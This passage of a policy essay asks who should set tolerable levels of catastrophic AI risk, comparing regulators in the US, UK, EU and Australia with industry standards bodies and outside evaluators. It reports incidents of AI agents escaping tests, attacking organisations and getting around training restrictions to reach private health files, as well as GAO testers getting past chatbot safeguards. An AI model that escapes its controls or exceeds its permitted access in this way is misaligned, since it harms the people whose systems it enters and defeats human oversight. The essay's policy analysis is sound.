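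The public was angry anyway. At a congressional hearing, politicians focused on an estimate that GM's repair would have cost 57 cents a car, much as Ford's critics had focused on the $11 figure. GM paid $900 million in 2015 to settle a criminal case. So a company can provoke outrage without writing down a price for a life, if people believe it let customers die to save a trivial sum.

Valukas also found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want them to. Federal regulators published a 2008 GM training presentation that warned staff against words such as "deathtrap" and suggested writing "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". GM had evidently learned that embarrassing documents could harm it, but these habits made it harder for its staff, and later for investigators, to see that people were dying and to find out who had decided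 to do nothing.

### Altman and the "bad things"

On 4 October 2026 Politico published an interview in which Sam Altman explained how OpenAI's views on regulation differ from Anthropic's. He said that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers and for "people having the agency". According to *‘Should accept some bad things happening’*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, the bad things he mentioned were major hacks, scams and other misuse. He said he wouldn't accept a deal that prevented all of them, because he expected people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm with AI. He also objected to a single laboratory controlling access to the technology.

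Altman also said he would not "accept really catastrophic risk", such as "a serious loss of control to AI", according to The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*. Digital Trends reports that he backed tougher regulation in some areas and agreed with Amodei's call to slow the most advanced AI development.

A year earlier, Altman had said that he expected "some really bad stuff to happen because of the technology" (Dataconomy, 2025). That was a prediction that a worried critic of AI could also have made. In 2026 he told the public what it should put up with, and his company profits when the public does so.

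Some critics rejected the bargain outright. Joshua Topolsky, a co-founder of the technology site The Verge, wrote that "no one should accept it or acquiesce to it", according to Common Dreams (2026). Adam Carlson, who runs a polling firm, objected that Altman talked about accepting bad things without saying which ones. Patrick Gaspard of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, complained about the industry's "massive profits" and said the companies don't know the limits of what they are releasing.

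Other people objected to Altman's role. Cybernews' *Planes crashing, Teslas killing pedestrians* reports that Illinois governor JB Pritzker said Altman shouldn't decide which bad things humanity has to accept. The privacy company Proton wrote that Altman was happy to accept bad things "as long as they happen to you". Senator Bernie Sanders asked whether the bad things included mass unemployment, a financial crisis or "mass extinction".

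Altman had already ruled out accepting anything like extinction, but Common Dreams left that limit out of its article on his remark. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future* reported that Altman didn't "buy into" catastrophic risks, when he had said that he wouldn't accept them. A company that publishes a qualified risk level should expect people to repeat the number without the qualifications.

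The limit is also vaguer than it sounds. If Altman meant that he would accept no chance of losing control of AI, OpenAI would probably have to stop building frontier models, since nobody can show that the chance is zero. If he meant that he would accept a small chance, he didn't say how small. It is unclear, too, when a major hack becomes a catastrophe. OpenAI's own framework counts hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as severe harm, and a large enough cyberattack could cause that much.

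These reactions came within days from politicians, commentators and a company, and reporters had reason to choose the angriest ones. They show which objections came readily to mind, but not how most people felt or whether the full interview would have changed their minds.

### What people object to

People make trade-offs between safety and cost themselves, so they can't be objecting to all of them. Viscusi points out that millions of drivers pay extra for side airbags, but few buy a tank-like Hummer. Government agencies also put a value on lives, often in public documents, and seldom become notorious for it. Tetlock's work suggests that many people accept such trade-offs as long as nobody makes them look closely.

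Much of the criticism of Altman was about who was doing the weighing. Pritzker objected on grounds of consent, and Proton on grounds of conflict of interest. The usual defence of companies is also weakest on this point. Viscusi argues that when customers understand a product's risks, companies can learn from their choices how much safety to provide. He adds that government regulation can supply the incentives for risks the market doesn't price. The risk from a frontier model falls mainly on people who aren't its customers, so his reasoning doesn't justify letting a developer choose the level of risk for them.

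None of these experiments shows how much the public's reaction depends on who makes the decision. Viscusi's respondents judged only companies. A researcher could test this by giving people the same calculation and telling some that it came from a car maker and others that it came from a regulator or a panel of citizens. The Pinto memorandum is weak evidence that the decision-maker matters, since the same $200,000 figure harmed Ford far more than it harmed the agency that produced it.

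Companies seem to fare worse when they state the trade-off openly. Viscusi's comparison is the best evidence, because he varied the analysis and kept the type of accident the same. GM's experience shows that silence doesn't prevent anger, at least once the deaths are known. But silence may keep the deaths hidden for years, which a company's lawyers may find attractive.

### The incentive to leave the number out

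Suppose Company A from the earlier example publishes its limit of a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 100,000 people. A journalist can multiply the two numbers and write that A is prepared to kill 100 people a year. Company B's limit of 1 in 100,000 works out to one expected death a year, which still makes a damaging headline. Company C privately tolerates a 1 in 100 chance, or 1,000 expected deaths a year, but promises in its framework only to keep risk "acceptable". The journalist therefore has no number to report for C, the most dangerous of the three.

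If a disaster then happened, lawyers could show the jury A's and B's numbers. Viscusi's results suggest that B couldn't count on much credit for being stricter, although he tested the value that car makers put on a life, and people might react differently to a limit on the probability of disaster. C's lawyers would have an easier time, unless someone found an internal document giving the 1 in 100 figure. So C has a reason not to write the figure down even in private, and its staff may then never discuss whether it is too high.

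This may be one reason why every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in SaferAI's assessment. There is no direct evidence of that, and there are innocent explanations, mainly that nobody can estimate these probabilities well. Whatever the cause, asking one company to publish a number means asking it to accept a penalty that its rivals avoid. Critics who respond to a published number only with outrage make the next company less likely to publish one. But they need the number to object to it, and the outrage over the Pinto did some good. In 1978, after the federal agency had decided to act, Ford agreed to recall about 1.4 million cars and fit better protection for the fuel tank.

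A law could require every developer to state its tolerance in the same form. Journalists could then compare the companies, and C would look worse than A and B. Lawmakers could also keep the published figure out of court, much as the United States did with road safety records. Congress wanted states to survey their dangerous junctions, but the states feared that injured drivers would use the surveys to sue them, so federal law bars the use of those records as evidence in such cases. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 2003. But victims lose evidence under such a rule, and Grimshaw's case depended on Ford's own records to show what the company knew. A narrower rule could protect the published tolerance and leave test results and internal warnings available as evidence.

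Securities law, by contrast, makes silence riskier than disclosure. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, which helps explain why Anthropic told investors that it might no longer understand how its own systems work. The people a catastrophe would kill have no similar way to make a developer disclose how high a probability of disaster it would accept.

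## Is it true that no public body is competent to set the level?

A law that made every developer disclose its risk limit, or imposed one limit on all of them, would need a public body to enforce it, and some people doubt that any government has one. This matters because Buchanan and Keohane's test compares an institution with its feasible alternatives, so the companies' case is stronger if no public body could do better.

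The strongest argument that no public body is competent to set the level is that frontier developers have the models, the computers to run them and many of the people who understand them best. A government agency sees less of the evidence and may take years to write a rule, by which time the models have changed. It could only guess at a limit, and a bad guess would keep a useful model off the market or let a dangerous one through. On this view, no public body can set the level well, now or soon, so the companies have to do it.

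### Who makes the claim

The leading developers' public positions are milder than the claim that no public body is competent. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), industry insiders worry that CAISI, the American testing centre, lacks the expertise and money to examine frontier models properly. That complaint concerns only one agency, and the Associated Press reports that OpenAI responded to the centre's weakness by asking policymakers to give it more money and support. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has also called for federal safety standards and a regulator. Anthropic hopes that national regulators will eventually judge developers' safety arguments.

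Meta and Nvidia come closer to the strong claim. ETV Bharat reports that Meta doesn't want any public or private body to govern AI and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, calls safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves, and says regulation could slow innovation. But Meta's position is about who should be responsible, not who is able to be. Huang doesn't address the level, because an engineer can make a model safer without knowing how safe it has to be.

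The full claim is more a common view than any one company's policy. Laura MacCleery (2026) writes in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* that the conventional reading is that AI is hard to regulate, the technology moves too fast and lawmakers lack technical expertise. MacCleery, who has campaigned for safety rules for 25 years, thinks this reading is wrong.

### Expertise, power and will

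A competent body needs enough expertise to judge whether a model is within a limit, the legal power to inspect the model and stop its release, and the will to use that power against a company that is valuable, popular or well connected. A body can have one of these without the others.

Choosing how much risk to accept is a value judgement, so expertise matters less than the claim assumes. Dutch members of parliament, for example, vote on flood risk without knowing how to design a dike. Governments do need experts to tell them what a limit would cost and whether a particular model meets it.

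### The American testing centre

CAISI has some expertise. It employs software engineers, research scientists and specialists in cyber and biological security, though NIST, its parent agency, describes the teams as small. In May 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) compares this with the $2.1 billion the FDA spends on overseeing drugs, 210 times as much. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director.

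CAISI has no power to stop a release. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, including making voluntary agreements with developers, helping industry write voluntary standards and running unclassified evaluations. CAISI also has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so part of its job is to resist foreign regulators who might stop a release.

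The administration has shown little interest in changing this. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the centre's first name change in 2025, he said that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed.

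CAISI still publishes guidance. In October, it and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) exceed their instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that one practice is to assess the risks before a training run and start only when leadership is satisfied, which leaves the company to decide what risk is acceptable.

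The White House is also taking closer control of the centre. It plans to bring three senior CAISI officials into the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information. The Associated Press reports that some people thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and money, while others feared that politicians would alter or bury findings that embarrassed the industry.

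Other parts of the American government have shown they can test models. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators got past the safeguards of all four in less than 12 hours each and assembled plans that GAO considered largely viable. GAO accepted Anthropic's point that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. A regulator enforcing a numerical limit would also have to estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe, which is much harder than getting past a safeguard.

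### Britain's institute

UK AISI is the best evidence that governments can understand frontier models. The British government set it up in 2023, and an undated opinion article in European Business Review puts its staff at over 150. An Associated Press comparison implies a budget of about $80 million a year. In late 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

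However, the institute can't forbid a release. Companies let it test their models voluntarily, and Britain, according to the same opinion article, "does not even have a law to implement". If UK AISI's staff found that a model was too dangerous, they could warn the company and the government, but the company could still release it. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Britain has people who could advise on such a law, but its government hasn't passed one.

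UK AISI's expertise has limits too. Its staff depend on the access that companies choose to give them. As Ziosi and colleagues describe, nobody can reliably predict real-world harm from laboratory tests. But the companies can't either, so this difficulty is no reason to prefer their judgement.

### The EU's AI Office

The European Union has the legal power that the American and British bodies lack. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to a model. If it has serious grounds to suspect a large-scale risk, it can order a company to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.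 Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

The EU AI Office has real but limited expertise. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the unit recruited researchers from Oxford, Google and UK AISI. But the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, when the Commission appointed an official with a doctorate in neuroscience and no direct experience of AI safety. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser.

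More staff are on the way. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units that enforce the rules have 71 people and expect about 40 more posts in 2027. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

In late August the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets, one about the safety, outside testing and monitoring of models, and one about copyright and training data, which went to more than 30 companies.

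The office then turned to incidents from the summer. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests. The office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She said it lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The companies replied on 24 November (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, 2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes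 Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far.

Four months after it gained its powers, the AI Office had not fined a frontier developer. This may be ordinary caution, since Virkkunen says enforcement always starts with requests for information. But using the powers could also provoke the United States. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation (Joana Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

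It is also unclear when the AI Act starts to apply to a model. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market, which would exclude a model still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the office wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A court may have to decide whether that is right. On the official's reading, the office could act after an escape but would have had little say over the test that led to it.

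The AI Office also has no set level of risk to enforce, because the EU's Code of Practice lets companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk. Risto Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that three campaign groups have asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims, since the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. At present the office is better placed to punish a company for assessing risk badly than to tell it what level of risk is acceptable.

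### Australia's planned regulator

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health statistics. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), the agent ran on a prototype model that got around its restrictions during training and reached a section containing private files. OpenAI told the Australian government in September by messaging a general inbox that staff checked once a day. It later apologised for the breach and for its slow response. Boston 25 News reports that it isn't clear whether the breach violated any Australian law.

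On 10 November Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced that Australia would create a regulator for frontier AI, with advice from the Australian AI Safety Institute. A law firm's summary, Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
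- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- report incidents quickly
- publish a safety framework
- adapt to new standards as the technology changes

The government promised "significant penalties" but published no draft law. It hasn't said which companies the rules would cover, when they would start or how large the penalties would be. It also hasn't defined a "serious risk", and that definition will largely determine whether the regulator or the company sets the level of risk. If the law leaves the term vague and requires companies only to manage such risks, the companies will still largely set the level themselves.

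A medium-sized country with none of the leading developers can still propose conditions for entering its market. But an Australian ban wouldn't stop OpenAI from training a model in America, and the June breach happened during training.

### Does expertise follow money and a mandate?

Supporters of regulation reply that governments get expertise by creating a regulator and paying for it. American nuclear regulators, for example, had legal authority before they developed their methods. UK AISI went from nothing to testing unreleased models in about a year. Raising CAISI's budget to the British level would cost about $70 million a year, or roughly 3% of what the FDA spends on regulating drugs.

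The companies could pay for it. Since 1992 drug makers have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviewers. But an agency that depends on an industry's fees may be slower to refuse its products.

This reply is weakest on staffing. The EU's AI Office had a law to enforce and posts to fill, but its safety unit still went a year and a half without a permanent head. A regulator can partly make up for a shortage of staff by putting the burden of proof on the company, because checking an argument takes fewer people than producing one. But the checkers still have to be competent, as the review of the Nimrod crash showed.

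### Opposition to the missing regulators

Some of the people who object to regulators have helped keep them weak. In March 2026 the White House published a framework that urged Congress to rely on existing agencies and "industry-led standards" rather than create a new AI regulator. MacCleery also describes how Colorado's legislature cut back the state's AI law after more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to weaken it. She concludes that public bodies are weak because people spent decades weakening them.

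Colorado's law was mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it's a poor example of opposition to limits on catastrophic risk. A company can also oppose a badly written bill in good faith. The reply is valid against a company or official who resists every proposed regulator and then cites the lack of one, but it doesn't answer OpenAI's complaint about CAISI, because OpenAI asked for more money for the centre. It also doesn't show that a competent body exists, since CAISI still has only $10 million, whoever is to blame for that.

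### Does the choice then fall to the company?

Even if no public body could set the level, a company wouldn't gain the right to set it. When a passenger collapses on a plane with no doctor on board, someone with first-aid training may step in, and few people would ask who authorised her. But she didn't cause the illness, waiting might kill the patient, and she would hand over to a doctor as soon as one appeared. A developer creates the danger by training or releasing its model, and it can usually wait without putting anyone's life at immediate risk.

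If the lack of a regulator gave companies the authority to set the level of risk, every company would have it. Company A and Company B, whose limits differ by a factor of a hundred, can't both have the right to set the level for everybody.

The companies also do badly on the test that the claim applies to governments. Virkkunen says they sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. OpenAI told Australia about the June breach three months after it happened. Anthropic and METR had the same private data and still couldn't be sure whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. Developers do know more about their models than any public body does, but that doesn't mean they know enough.

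### Approval that nobody can check

A weak regulator could do more harm than none, because people might trust its approval. An American scheme already shows signs of this problem. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Participating companies are then asked to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them.

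The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports. It later refused to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. If a company announced that its model had been through this process, the public couldn't tell whether the tests were strict.

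Official approval can also take away other protections. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that patients generally couldn't sue under state law over the design of a medical device that the FDA had specifically approved. If Congress shielded AI developers in a similar way, a careless approval would leave the public worse off than no approval, because it would weaken the threat of lawsuits without adding a real check.

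This is a good argument against having a body like today's CAISI approve releases, but a weaker one against letting it refuse them or report publicly what it couldn't verify. GAO did something similar when it reported the limits of its tests along with its findings.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting for a competent regulator can also do harm. The AI Act became law in August 2024, but the AI Office could not enforce it against frontier developers until August 2026. If a company had to hold back a model for those two years, and the model would have saved 1,000 lives a year, perhaps by speeding up medical research, the delay would lead to 2,000 deaths.

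Suppose the company also estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the model will cause a disaster that kills 100,000 people. Waiting would then avoid 20 expected deaths. If every death counts the same, the company should release the model unless the true chance of disaster is above 1 in 100 a year, a hundred times its estimate.

That is a serious reason not to demand a perfect regulator first. But it depends on two numbers from the company, which earns more if the first is high and the second is low. The public would bear both the harm from the delay and the risk of the release, so the example doesn't show that the company should choose between them. It suggests that a rough public check within months could be more useful than a thorough one after several years.

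### Where the claim holds in December 2026

No public body yet has the expertise, power and will to set a level of catastrophic risk and hold frontier developers to it, but one could become competent. Britain has built much of the expertise, and the EU has taken much of the legal power.

In the United States, the narrower claim is true of CAISI on all three counts, but Congress could change that. According to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has called for legislation on AI safety threats and promised an early hearing on AI risks.

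Britain has a public body with the expertise to set the level, but none with the legal power. The EU has the legal power but lacks at least some of the expertise, and the Commission's decision on OpenAI and Anthropic will be the first real evidence of whether it is willing to use that power. Even a firm decision would apply only to the European market, and an American developer could go on training and using a model in the United States.

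Australia has shown some will to regulate, but it has no regulator yet. Until its parliament passes a law, a government that finds another company's agent in its systems may again be unsure whether the company has done anything illegal.

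## Can outside evaluators or a standards body founded by the companies supply the missing authority?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a private body that would write common safety standards for frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Both plans would probably help the public learn more about the risks, but it's less clear that they would change who decides how much risk is acceptable.

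### How the Standards Authority came about

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief executive at the time, called for a new American standards body. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggested that industry pay most of the cost, because good testers and large-scale tests are expensive. The body's board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community.

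The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release. The testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis would also apply this requirement to foreign models. The body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

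Altman and Elon Musk both called the proposal thoughtful, according to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026). So did people who usually dislike regulation, such as David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who preferred it to direct government control. Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency with the power from its first day to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

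The White House considered a public version of the standards body, under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, helped develop the proposal, and officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled. The fullest public account is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site that relays a report by The Information. It attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the draft didn't win enough support inside the administration, which is compatible with 李's account. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything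 more.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. Their working name for the body is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

As 李 describes the plan, the authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also spell out how each company should carry out its existing safety promises. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with CAISI. The group had discussed possible leaders, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and possible scientific advisers,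 including METR's founder, Beth Barnes, but had not yet contacted some of them.

No launch was publicly known by early December, and the companies haven't said what the authority could do to a member that breaks its rules. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

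### Whose level would it test against?

According to ETV Bharat, the authority's main role would be to set practical benchmarks for the three companies' public safety commitments. On that description, each company would still choose its own level of risk, and the authority would check whether it had met its commitments.

Such checks would still be useful. Suppose two developers each promise that their models will answer fewer than 1 in 20 dangerous questions, but one tests with crude questions and the other hires experts to disguise its questions. The same score would then mean very different things. A shared test would let outsiders compare the two models. A shared format might also force Company C, which promises only "acceptable" risk, to define that term.

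But if the authority asks only whether each company meets its own limit, it will approve a model from Company A that carries a hundred times the risk Company B would allow.

Hassabis's original proposal would go further once testing became compulsory, because a model can only "pass" if someone has chosen a pass mark. Whoever chose the mark would in effect choose how much risk the public bears, even if the mark were a test score rather than a number of deaths. The authority in the companies' version could also end up setting a common level of risk if it ruled on what counts as a "strong argument" that a model is safe, a phrase Anthropic leaves open in its recommendations to the industry. It would then have more power and would need a better account of who gave it that power.

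A check before release also comes too late to prevent some harms. OpenAI's agent got into the Australian health portal during training, so a 30-day review before release would not have stopped it.

### What the SEC adds to FINRA

All these proposals are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. It writes and enforces rules, licenses people who sell securities, monitors the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

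FINRA also has a public supervisor, the SEC. FINRA has to file rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can block them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules itself. A broker FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, so a firm can't escape a strict rule by resigning.

Suppose the Standards Authority lets a model answer 1 in 100 dangerous biology questions, and its members want to raise the limit to 1 in 20 because a rival has released a less restricted model. If a public agency supervised the authority, the members would have to publish and defend the change, and the agency could refuse it. Without a supervisor, they could adopt it at their next board meeting.

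SEC supervision also gives FINRA authority that it couldn't get from its members. Voters elect Congress, Congress passed the laws that let private bodies regulate brokers, and the president appoints the SEC's commissioners with the Senate's consent. Voters who object to FINRA can therefore complain to officials they elected, though those officials oversee it only indirectly. Congress also told FINRA that its rules must serve purposes such as preventing fraud and protecting investors. It has never said how much catastrophic risk from AI is tolerable. An agency supervising an AI body today could check that the body followed its procedures, but would have no legal standard for judging the level of risk it allowed.

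FINRA has many critics even though it has a supervisor. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it, and that a former head of enforcement thinks its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to obey the rules. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but labelled none in the first year. A consultancy that advises securities lawyers counted at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. The consultancy's clients make money from suing brokers, so its count may be too high, but zero still seems too low.

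The American nuclear industry is a more encouraging example. Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and is widely credited with improving them. Its inspectors criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators there had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. The institute's criticism then helped force out the company's leaders. The institute was probably a better judge than the regulator of how the plant was run, but the owners took the institute more seriously after the regulator closed their reactors.

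### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an agreement with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. The official title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", though most people call it the White House accord. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes much of the text. Each company promises to have four layers of control:

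- internal controls that monitor what models can do, and stop them from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it voluntary, and a company that ignored it would face no penalty under it. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, they didn't name a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

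The companies met officials on 3 December to agree on dates. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and put minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

The deadlines give the accord some substance, but companies still choose the level of risk. The auditor checks whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If Company C builds a filter meant to stop half of all dangerous requests, and it does, the auditor can report that it works. The signatories also declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". President Trump's signature under that statement is some evidence that the elected government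 is content to let companies decide, but he didn't approve any particular level of risk, and Congress wasn't a party.

### An evaluator who disagrees with the limit

In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" at Anthropic, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. This would be a real improvement on the usual arrangement, in which a company grants access one release at a time, at its own discretion and under a non-disclosure agreement (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). An evaluator with permanent access can also watch how the company uses models internally, long before any release.

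Suppose an evaluator at Company A estimates that a new model has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 100,000 people. A's limit is 1 in 1,000, so the evaluator can show that A is about to break its own policy. This puts the evaluator in a strong position, because A has to dispute the estimate or explain publicly why it is ignoring its own limit.

Now suppose the estimate is 1 in 2,000. A's policy allows the release, but the evaluator thinks no company should accept a risk above 1 in 100,000. The evaluator can object in private, publish the objection if the contract permits, or resign. A resignation might embarrass A, but A could hire an evaluator less likely to object.

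The same problem arose with credit-rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2008. The banks that sold complex mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them and could choose which agency to use. Nguyen and her colleagues think industry-funded evaluation of AI could create a similar conflict of interest. They propose that only neutral funders pay for defining "safe", while the companies pay for shared testing equipment. They would also tie each company's funding to a multi-year guarantee of access, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either.

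Letting the evaluator veto a release would deal with much of the conflict of interest, since a non-profit evaluator doesn't earn more if the model goes on sale. But the evaluator, which the public didn't elect either, would then be choosing the level of risk for everybody. METR's staff know how to measure what a model can do, but like the physicists who assessed the Brookhaven collider, they have no special knowledge of how small the chance of a catastrophe has to be to be acceptable.

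### Ball's licensed regulators and California's laws

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed giving private bodies some public authority. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that a government should license private organisations to write safety standards and certify developers that meet them. A developer could choose whether to take part. If it did, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model could not sue it for damages.

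Ball argues that government agencies struggle to keep technical standards up to date, while lawsuits leave companies unsure what a court will later consider reasonable. Private bodies could hire experts and revise their standards quickly, and legal protection would give developers a reason to join without a mandate. The government would keep indirect control because it could withdraw the licence of a body that ignored violations. The legal protection wouldn't cover a developer that had been reckless.

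A licensing scheme does better on authorisation than the Standards Authority, because a legislature would have to create it. But licensed bodies would compete for customers. If one certified companies that accept a yearly risk of up to 1 in 1,000, and another insisted on 1 in 100,000, Company A would go to the first, and Company B might follow to save money. The government could prevent this by requiring every licensed body to use the same minimum standard, but then the government would be deciding how much risk is acceptable.

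The legal protection is the bigger difficulty. Lawsuits are one of the few outside checks on frontier developers, and Ball's scheme would bar some of them without the agreement of the people who might need to sue. That might be justified in exchange for a strict standard, but not a weak one.

California enacted two laws on independent verifiers in 2026. Senate Bill 813, as first proposed in 2025, was close to Ball's idea. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would have had a defence against some lawsuits. Assembly Bill 1405 would originally have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Public control over who may act as a verifier makes it harder for a company to hire an unqualified one who will favour it, a useful safeguard after cases like the Nimrod. But a state can approve verifiers without setting a standard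 for how safe a model must be.

### Capture, cost and the law that might not follow

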